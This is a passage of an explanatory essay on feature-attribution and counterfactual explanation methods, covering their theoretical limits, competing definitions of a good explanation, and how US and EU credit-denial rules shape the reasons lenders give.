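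The models $x$ and $x + 6x(1-x)$ each have one feature, and both output 0 at $x=0$ and 1 at $x=1$. With a reference of 0, any complete method must give the feature an attribution of 1 at $x=1$ in both models. But the slopes there are 1 and −5. Increasing $x$ to 1.1 raises the first model's output to 1.1 and lowers the second's to 0.44. Someone who sees only the attribution can't tell whether increasing $x$ would raise or lower the output.

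The main theorem extends this to models with many features. Suppose a user looks at the attributions and guesses which of two ways a model responds to small changes in one feature, for instance whether the output rises or falls. The user has one worst-case success rate across models whose output rises and another across models whose output falls. According to the theorem, these two rates can't add up to more than 1. Tossing a coin gives a rate of one half in each case, so the attributions guarantee nothing better than random guessing.

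The proof constructs one model that rises near the input and another that falls, then adjusts both farther from the input until their attributions match, so the user can't tell them apart. A user who answers "rises" with probability $q$ is right about the rising model with probability $q$ and about the falling one with probability $1-q$. The construction works only if the reference data extend beyond the region the user is asking about and the type of model is flexible enough to allow the adjustments. Neural networks of reasonable size are, but linear models aren't.

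Because the theorem concerns the worst case, SHAP could still be right about most of the models that people train. Bilodeau and colleagues also average over the simple models $ax^n - x$, where $a$ comes from a standard normal distribution. When $n=2$, $x=1$, and the reference values average 0 and their squares average 0.75, the attribution is positive only if $a$ exceeds 4. The slope is positive if $a$ exceeds 0.5, so the two have opposite signs in 31% of these models.

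Their general result puts this rate between 25% and 50%, but it seems to omit a condition on the average of the reference values. In the same example, the rate falls to 15% if that average is 0.75 instead of 0.

They then trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. They used each explanation method to predict whether raising or lowering a feature by up to a tenth of its range would give the higher output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing on almost every dataset. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular tasks, but no method did much better than guessing on images.

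SHAP probably did poorly on the first question partly because of how the researchers interpreted its attributions. They took a higher attribution as a sign that raising the feature would raise the output. But in a linear model whose output rises with income, SHAP gives a below-average income a negative attribution, which they would take as a sign that raising the income would lower the output. The same problem may explain why integrated gradients generally did better with each feature's minimum as the reference, since no value can then be below the reference. Still, the researchers cite earlier work that used attributions in a similar way, so their test reflects how people have used them in practice.

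### Asking the model directly

A user who can state the question precisely may not need an attribution. Suppose the declined applicant wants to know how many of the three missed payments to clear. Three more runs of the loan model give scores of 4.19 with two missed payments, 3.50 with one and 1.60 with none. The bank declines applicants who score above 4, so clearing two payments is enough. Neither gradient times input nor occlusion gives this answer.

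If a feature can take any value in a range, no number of runs can cover every value, so the user also needs a limit on how fast the output can change. Suppose the output changes by at most 1 for each unit of the feature, and the user wants to detect any change of 0.1 or more as the feature rises by up to one unit. If the output has changed by 0.1 at some value, it must also differ from the original output at every value less than 0.1 away, so ten evenly spaced runs are certain to find a difference. Bilodeau and colleagues prove a similar result for randomly chosen runs, whose probability of finding the effect approaches 1 as their number grows.

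The number of runs needed rises exponentially with the number of features that can change together. For ten pixels that might contain a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that roughly 20,000 runs would detect an effect more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. The limit on the rate of change may also be unknown for a large network, or too loose to help.

Direct queries also require the user to know what to ask. An engineer who doesn't suspect that a network relies on a watermark won't test for it, but might notice it on a heat map. Even an attribution with no guarantee can be useful if it suggests a test that the engineer then runs on the model.

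### What an explanation rules out

Bilodeau and colleagues test whether attributions answer a particular question. Günther and colleagues ask whether an explanation supports any new conclusion about the model's other predictions. Let $\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}$ be all the models of a known type that make the prediction the user has seen, and let $\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}$ be those that would also receive the same explanation. The explanation is informative if, for some sample size $n$,

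$$\Pr_{S}\big(\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}|_S \subsetneq \mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}|_S\big) > 0,$$

where $S$ is a random sample of $n$ inputs and $\mathcal{F}|_S$ is the set of prediction patterns that the models in $\mathcal{F}$ can produce on it.

For example, suppose the user knows that a model with one feature is linear and that it outputs 5 at $x=2$. Many lines pass through that point, but a gradient of 3 rules out all of them except $3x-1$. An explanation that only repeats the prediction is perfectly faithful but rules out none of these lines.

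Anchors and counterfactuals, like gradients and Shapley values, can be uninformative if the model could be complicated enough. An anchor is a rule, such as "two or more missed payments and an income below 20,000", together with the share of matching cases that get the same decision. If that share is 95% and the model could be a decision tree of any depth, the exceptions could be anywhere, so any finite sample of other applicants could receive any combination of decisions. A counterfactual found by an ordinary search gives one approved record, but a deep enough tree could decline every record around it. More explanations of the same kind don't help, because such a tree can fit any finite number of them.

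NeurIPS (2026), a machine-learning conference, lists an invited talk on this work for 9 December 2026 in Paris. The speaker, Ulrike von Luxburg, supervised the research with Sebastian Bordt. The talk's title begins "Why informative explanations only exist for simple functions", which is a stronger claim than the paper's results support. An anchor without exceptions is informative even for trees of unlimited depth, because every record in its region gets the same decision. The nearest possible counterfactual is also informative, because every closer record must get the original decision, though most programs can't guarantee that they have found the nearest one. The talk's abstract limits the conclusion to most of the widely used methods and proposes improving explanations by attaching concrete, valid interpretations to them.

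Bilodeau and colleagues seem more positive about the gradient, which they consider reliable for small enough changes. The two results are compatible because how small a change must be depends on the model and can't be determined from the gradient.

Being informative is a weak requirement. Shapley values are informative for trees with at most 20 levels, for instance, but the proof relies on a sample of about a million inputs, so the guarantee may have no practical use.

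Failing the test isn't always serious either, because the test counts only conclusions that are certain. An explanation could make some models much more likely than others without ruling any out. Günther and colleagues leave a version based on probabilities to future work. They call informativeness necessary but not sufficient for a good explanation, yet they accept that uninformative explanations can be useful for exploring data or debugging. So informativeness seems necessary only where users need conclusions they can rely on.

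### Three objections to defining first

**Different explanations can complement each other.** For the model $x + 6x(1-x)$, the attribution of 1 means that the output is higher than at the reference, and the slope of −5 means that it is now falling. Neither alone shows that the output peaked somewhere in between, but together they do. Bove and colleagues likewise suggest that disagreement between faithful explanations may provide diversity that could help users. *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (Xuan, Sokol and colleagues, 2025) proposes designing explanations in pairs, so that the second clears up likely misreadings of the first.

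This is a good argument against insisting on a single explanation. But each explanation in a complementary pair still needs its own definition, because the two numbers help only if we know what each one measures. If a program labelled both "importance", 1 and −5 would look like a contradiction.

**Quality depends on the user.** A formula with 200 terms may correctly describe a loan decision but not help the applicant. *In Terms of Explainability* (2026) defines an explanation as information that helps a member of a target group understand something, in a particular context and for a particular goal. *Addressing the Selection Problem in Explainable AI* (2026) also judges explanation techniques relative to what the user knows. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) adds that what a person knows is private, so no single answer is certain to explain a decision to everyone.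 If these views are right, no definition that mentions only the model and the explanation can establish what makes an explanation good for all users.

But they don't remove the need for a correct answer. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), the goodness criteria and the grasp-ability test* (2018) distinguishes a correct explanation from one that is good for a given audience, and notes that if the only aim were to make doctors trust a diagnosis, a hypnotic explanation would be ideal. The applicant who asks how many missed payments to clear may need simpler words than an engineer would, but the answer is two for both.

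**Research can refine a definition as it goes.** Deep learning researchers found methods that worked long before they had a theory of why. In the 1930s, mathematicians proposed several definitions of what a procedure can compute, then proved them equivalent. Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg use this as their example of a successful formal definition. Attempts to define feature importance have diverged instead, but the dispute over KernelSHAP, for example, led researchers to distinguish marginal from conditional values.

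Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, discuss this objection and doubt that research on explanations will progress as deep learning did. They argue that deep-learning researchers could see accuracy improve, whereas research on explanations has no comparably clear sign of progress. They used a language model to classify 617 papers on explaining models, drawn from three major conferences. By this classification, 77% proposed a new method, but only 11% formally defined any objective for explanations. The second figure is rough, because the language model's answers differed from the researchers' on 12% of a small sample.

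Their survey of 34 researchers and practitioners gives the other side some support. About 44% said that explanation methods had helped significantly in a recent project, and another 32% said moderately. The same share that reported significant help also said that not knowing how to check an explanation's quality was a difficulty. People therefore seem to benefit from explanations without a settled definition of a good one, or at least think they do. Moshkovitz and colleagues warn that satisfied users may have been more likely to respond, and that earlier research found practitioners enthusiastic about explanations they had misunderstood.

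Moshkovitz and colleagues also say that definitions come first logically, but not necessarily in time. A researcher may start with a method or a practical problem, as long as the goals and tests eventually match. This concession seems right and answers most of the objection. Researchers can explore without a definition, but they need one to say which of two methods did better.

Defining a good explanation first does matter when the people giving and receiving the explanation have opposing interests. Bordt and colleagues point out that a bank can choose the explanation algorithm, its settings, the reference data and the exact shape of the model. If the bank can also define a good explanation after seeing the results, it can pick a definition that favours the explanation it prefers.

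### Lists of desirable properties

Instead of a single target, an analyst could ask for an explanation with several desirable properties. Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, collected the mathematical definitions of such properties and sorted most of them into four groups:

- **Robustness:** the explanation changes little when the input changes slightly.
- **Faithfulness:** it captures how the model makes its decisions.
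- **Low complexity:** people can understand it without much effort.
- **Homogeneity:** its quality, usually its faithfulness, is similar for different groups of people.

Papers often use different names for the same property. What one calls robustness, another may call stability or even fidelity.

The properties can also conflict. The most faithful explanation of a complicated model is the model itself, which nobody can understand. *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations* (2025) notes that an explanation people can understand will be only approximately correct. LIME handles this conflict by penalizing complicated explanations, but the analyst must choose the size of the penalty.

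Faithfulness can also conflict with robustness, as with the unchanging explanation that had perfect max-sensitivity. But Yeh and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, averaging an explanation over nearby inputs can improve both if the explanation changes much more erratically than the model does.

Homogeneity raises a question of fairness because an explanation method can be more faithful overall but less faithful for a minority. Suppose one method has an average error of 0.02 for the 90% of applicants in a majority group and 0.10 for everyone else, while another has an average error of 0.05 for both groups. The first has a lower overall error, 0.028, but its error for the minority is twice the second's. Subhash and colleagues mention a proposal to choose the method that does best for the worst-served group, which here is the second.

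How to settle these conflicts depends on what the explanation is for. Someone who will act on a list of features needs every feature on it to make a difference, and probably wants it to be short. A scientist looking for new protein interactions may accept some false leads, which further work can eliminate, but doesn't want to miss a real one. Defining a good explanation therefore requires both a list of properties and a decision about how much of one to give up for another.

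### A definition for each use

Some researchers still hope for a universal target. Another position paper, *Position* (2026), calls explainable AI "causality in disguise" and argues that the target is reality itself. Many requests for explanations do concern causes, but one prediction can raise several causal questions with different answers.

In an example from Haufe and colleagues, a doctor wants to know $y$, the severity of a disease, but the available measurement is $x_1 = y - x_2$, where $x_2$ is a disturbance unrelated to the disease. The best model adds $x_2$ back and outputs $x_1 + x_2$. For a patient with $x_1 = -2$ and $x_2 = 3$, the output is 1. With a reference of zero, integrated gradients and the Shapley value both assign −2 to $x_1$ and 3 to $x_2$. The disturbance gets the larger credit, although by itself it contains no information about the disease.

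If a technician mistypes $x_2$ as 4, the output rises to 2, but if the disturbance itself rises to 4, $x_1$ falls to −3 and the output stays at 1. An engineer worried about typing errors needs an explanation that gives $x_2$ credit, while a biologist looking for signs of the disease needs one that gives it none.

Haufe and colleagues propose that a feature should receive credit only if it is statistically associated with the outcome. They consider this formal requirement necessary for several common purposes, including checking models for faults. It suits the biologist but would be wrong for the engineer, even though it is precise. Their broader recommendation, to define correctness separately for each use, fits this case better than any single requirement could.

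Even a definition fixed for one use can leave several explanations equally good. Suppose the declined applicant asks how to get approved by changing only one entry in the file. Clearing two of the three missed payments would work, and so would cutting card use from 80% to 57% of the limit. To say which change is smaller, the bank would need to measure missed payments and card use on a common scale. Asking for the nearest approved record doesn't always produce a single answer either. If a model approves everyone with $x \le -1$ or $x \ge 1$, an applicant at $x=0$ is equally close to approval at $x=-1$ and at $x=1$.

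Ties like these may account for some of the more than 100 counterfactuals per person that Bordt and colleagues found. The XOR network posed a similar problem because both algorithms passed the same strict test. Neither answer is wrong in a true tie, and more computation can't break it.

The analyst can report all the tied explanations or choose among them using another criterion and justify it. An applicant would often benefit from seeing every option, because one may be much easier to carry out than another. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* notes that having a choice of explanations is useful when everyone involved has the same goal, as when data scientists debug their own company's model. But if a bank breaks the tie privately, it decides which reason the applicant hears.

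## Choosing a definition for notices of denied credit

When a US lender refuses a loan, it has to give reasons, so it needs a working definition of a good explanation. The law and the purpose of the notice determine part of that definition.

### What US law requires

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles anyone refused credit to a statement of the specific reasons. Under the U.S. Code's *§ 1691. Scope of prohibition*, the lender has 30 days from receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. A notice of denial, which lawyers call an adverse action notice, can include the reasons or explain how to request them.

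The detailed rules are in Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issues. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, the lender must give the "principal reason(s)" for the refusal, and it isn't enough to state that the applicant's score was too low. The official interpretation, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, adds several conditions:

- The reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored.
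- If a scoring system led to the refusal, the lender may name only factors in that system. It can't leave out a principal reason, even one whose link to credit risk is unclear to the applicant, such as the age of a car.
- If a single fact triggers an automatic refusal, such as a bankruptcy, the lender must name that fact.
- The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. "Length of residence" is enough.
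- There is no required number of reasons, but more than four are unlikely to help the applicant.

These conditions already exclude some explanations. A lender relying on conditional Shapley values, for example, might name a factor that its system never scored.

The official interpretation doesn't prescribe a method for selecting the reasons, but it gives two examples. A lender can name the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for applicants at or slightly above the pass mark, or furthest below the average for all applicants. Any other method is acceptable if its results are "substantially similar" to those of either example.

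Both examples suit a traditional scorecard, which gives each factor its own points. If a model's factors interact, they have no separate scores to compare with an average, so it is unclear what another method's results would have to resemble.

### The rules in 2026

The CFPB took the position in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) that lenders must give specific reasons for denying credit even if their algorithms are too complex for them to identify those reasons accurately. On 12 May 2025 it withdrew this circular, along with a 2023 circular on the same subject and 65 other guidance documents.

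The withdrawal doesn't mean the agency now rejects the circular's reasoning. The CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) doesn't dispute the content of any of the withdrawn documents. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025) describes the withdrawal as not necessarily final, because the agency is still reviewing its guidance.

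A larger change to Regulation B followed in April 2026, effective 21 July, according to the US Government Accountability Office's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026). The new rule removes the "effects test", under which a neutral lending policy could be unlawful if it disproportionately harmed a protected group. Intentional discrimination remains illegal, including the use of neutral criteria that a lender designs as proxies for race or sex.

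The amendments in the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) do not change § 1002.9 or its official interpretation. One revised comment states that lenders with special credit programmes must still notify rejected applicants under § 1002.9. Lenders that use complex models must therefore still give accurate reasons, although the guidance that stated this explicitly is gone.

Regulators will have less information for checking the reasons lenders give small businesses for denying credit. According to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, a separate rule of 1 May 2026 removed these reasons from the data that lenders must report on small-business credit.

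### The Wells Fargo procedure

Nair and colleagues at Wells Fargo proposed a way to select the reasons for a notice, and the bank later filed a patent application for it. Shanklin and colleagues use this procedure as a case study of how far a real setting can justify the choices behind an explanation. It has four steps:

1. Group related features into factors that an applicant can understand. Several measures of credit history might form one factor.
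2. Choose an approved reference profile to compare with the applicant.
3. Divide the difference between their scores among the factors. Each factor's contribution is its Shapley value, with the approved profile as the fixed reference.
4. Name the factors with the largest contributions.

The score is the log-odds of default, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the predicted probability of default. Higher scores are worse.

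Shanklin and colleagues rewrite this procedure as a test of faithfulness, a variant of faithfulness correlation. If $x$ is the applicant, $s$ the score, $D$ a random group of factors replaced with the reference's values and $N$ a notice that names $k$ factors, the notice's faithfulness is

$$\text{Corr}_{D}\left(s(x) - s(x^{\setminus D}),\ \frac{|N \cap D|}{k}\right),$$

where $x^{\setminus D}$ is the applicant's record after the replacement. The test draws the groups with the same weights as KernelSHAP. A notice does well if the score tends to fall furthest when many of the factors it names are in the replaced group. For notices of equal length, this test gives exactly the same ranking as the average Shapley contribution of the named factors.

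The bank's notice is therefore the most faithful by this test. Whether it is the right test depends mainly on which reference profile it uses and how it treats factors that act together.

### How the reference changes the reasons

Suppose a model starts at −5 and adds points for four factors to get the log-odds of default. The bank declines anyone above −2, which is a default probability of about 12%. One applicant has 5.0 points, so their log-odds are 0 and their predicted probability of default is 50%. The factors don't interact, so each factor's contribution is the applicant's points for it minus the reference's.

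| Factor | Applicant's points | Strong profile: points | Contribution | Borderline profile: points | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card use | 1.6 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 0.3 |
| Missed payments | 1.5 | 0.0 | **1.5** | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| Short credit history | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.4 | **0.8** |
| Recent applications | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Total | 5.0 | 0.6 | 4.4 | 2.9 | 2.1 |

The bank would approve both reference profiles. A notice that gives two reasons would list missed payments and card use if the applicant is compared with the strong profile, but a short credit history and recent applications if the applicant is compared with the borderline profile. Both calculations are exact. Missed payments appear only in the first notice because the applicant's payment record is much worse than an excellent customer's but only slightly worse than that of someone who barely qualifies.

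Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference close to the approval threshold. A notice should explain why the bank declined the application instead of approving it, so the comparison should be with what approval requires. One of the two official methods makes this comparison. The comparison also serves the notice's educational purpose of showing applicants where they fell short so that they can improve or correct their records. Nair and colleagues allow such a reference, but their illustration uses a favourable profile at the 75th percentile of each feature.

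This seems right about the purpose of the notice, but the law supports it less clearly. The other official method compares the applicant with all applicants, many of whom may be far from the threshold. Suppose all applicants average 0.8, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.4 points, in the order of the table. The largest gaps are then 0.9 for missed payments and 0.8 for card use, which give the same two reasons as the strong profile. If the borderline profile's points are the averages for people who just passed, the bank can defend either notice by citing an official method.

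Choosing a borderline reference doesn't determine a single explanation either, because many different profiles lie near the pass mark. Another approved profile might have 0.2 points for card use, 0.9 for missed payments, 1.1 for credit history and 0.7 for recent applications. Its total is also 2.9, but the two largest contributions are now card use (1.4) and missed payments (0.6). Averaging over everyone just above the pass mark, as the official method does, reduces the effect of any one person's record, but the lender still has to decide how close to the pass mark those people must be.

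How the bank groups features can also change the notice. With the strong profile, suppose the bank splits missed payments into missed card payments, which contribute 0.8, and missed loan payments, which contribute 0.7. The top two reasons become card use and credit history. Missed payments disappear from the notice, although together they still contribute more than any other factor. The official interpretation doesn't specify how finely a lender should divide its factors.

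A longer notice can reduce these conflicts. With three reasons instead of two, the notices from the strong and borderline profiles in the table would both list missed payments and credit history. But a model with dozens of factors could still produce two four-reason notices with little in common.

### Factors that act together

The treatment of interactions is harder to justify. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high card use raise the log-odds by 4, but only when they occur together. Delinquency adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, whatever the other factors are.

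| Factor | Shapley contribution | Fall in the score if only this factor improves |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High card use | 2 | 4 |
| Delinquency | 3 | 3 |
| Inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The Wells Fargo procedure would name delinquency and inquiries. Correcting either of the other two factors would lower the score more, because their combined effect of 4 disappears when either one is removed. If the applicant needed the score to fall by 3.5 to qualify, reducing card use would be enough, but fixing only one of the named factors would not. If the card-use figure in the applicant's file were wrong, the notice would give them no reason to check it.

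The Shapley value avoids counting the same 4 points twice, which is a good reason to use it if "principal reasons" means the factors responsible for the largest shares of the gap. But the regulation doesn't define the phrase that way. A notice doesn't have to report contributions, so the lender has no legal need to divide the gap into shares.

Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone doesn't always work. Suppose a model instead adds a single penalty of 4 if *either* card use or credit history is bad, and an applicant has both problems. Fixing one leaves the penalty in place, so neither factor has any effect on its own and the notice might mention neither. The Shapley value gives each factor 2. Shanklin and colleagues therefore leave the question open and ask anyone who uses the Shapley ranking to explain how it helps the applicant.

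Another option is to name both interacting factors and explain that they matter together. The official interpretation doesn't require this explanation, but it doesn't appear to forbid it either.

### Selecting the explanation that suits the lender

Adverse action notices are also meant to discourage discrimination, on the theory that lenders who must explain their decisions are less likely to discriminate. This works only if the lender can't replace the real reason with a harmless one. A lender that can choose its explanation method has some room to do so without reporting a false number. In the example with four factors, a bank that didn't want to draw attention to its use of credit history, which tends to count against young people, could keep that factor out of the two-reason notice by adopting the strong profile.

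Counterfactual explanations allow the same kind of selection. In *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou took one rejected applicant from an Australian credit dataset and compared the changes that different algorithms proposed. Their table has nine algorithms or versions of algorithms, one of which found no counterfactual. The other eight gave these results:

| Algorithm | Entries changed, out of 14 |
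|---|---|
| DiCE | Other investments |
| SEDC | Bank account |
| CBR | Residence time, bank account |
| NICE, four versions | Between four and eight entries, always including residence time, employment time and savings |
| WIT | All 14, including sex |

For the same model and applicant, a lender using DiCE could tell them the problem was a lack of other investments, while one using SEDC would cite the bank account. Changing either would reverse the decision.

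The paper concludes that a provider can get any feature into the explanation by switching algorithms. For this applicant, sex, time at the bank, liability and the account reference appear only in WIT's explanation, which lists all 14 entries and so does little to steer attention to any one of them. Keeping a feature out is much easier. DiCE lists only other investments, and SEDC omits that feature, so a lender with just these two algorithms could hide any single feature. This is only one applicant, but the paper cites a study that found it feasible to include or exclude particular features across several datasets and models.

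Switching between algorithms of the same kind is also hard to notice. If a lender gave some applicants a counterfactual and others a chart of feature scores, the difference might attract attention. But counterfactuals look alike even when they come from different programs, or from one program with different settings. The researchers suggest that a provider might select explanations this way to avoid liability, promote its own beliefs or increase profit.

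US law somewhat limits a lender's choice of explanation method. A lender that used DiCE to select its reasons would have to show that the results were substantially similar to those of an official method. A counterfactual that changes one convenient entry may not meet that standard. An auditor could check the similarity if the model gives each factor its own points, but this would be much harder for a model with many interactions between factors.

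A lender could also commit to one algorithm, reference and grouping before seeing any applications. This would prevent it from picking a convenient explanation for each person, but the lender could still choose a rule that usually hides a factor it would rather not disclose. Shanklin and colleagues recommend reporting the chosen specification and justifying it, which would at least let outsiders dispute the rule.

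### The European judgment

European law requires a different kind of explanation. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, people subject to certain fully automated decisions can request "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted this phrase on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated the customer's creditworthiness too low.

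The Court held that the customer can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles that the agency actually applied to their personal data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, and it must show which of the customer's data the agency used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step in the calculation is enough. A complicated system doesn't excuse a company from this duty. The Court linked the right to the customer's ability to contest the decision, which requires understanding it.

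A bare list such as "length of residence, card use" can satisfy the US rule but would probably not satisfy the Court, because it doesn't explain how the lender used the data. A plausible explanation that doesn't match the model would fail under both, because the US interpretation refers to the factors actually scored and the Court refers to the principles actually applied.

The Court comes closest to selecting an explanation method when it suggests that the Austrian court could accept information about how far a change in the customer's data would have led to a different result. This resembles a counterfactual explanation, but the Court presents it as one acceptable possibility and doesn't say which changes the company should describe. The counterfactuals from DiCE and SEDC would both fit the description, as would either route to approval in the opening loan example: clearing two missed payments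 or cutting card use to 57%.

The Court held that if a company believes the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the customer may see. This allows the authority or court to examine how the system works, but doesn't oblige it to check whether the company tried several explanations and chose the one it liked best.
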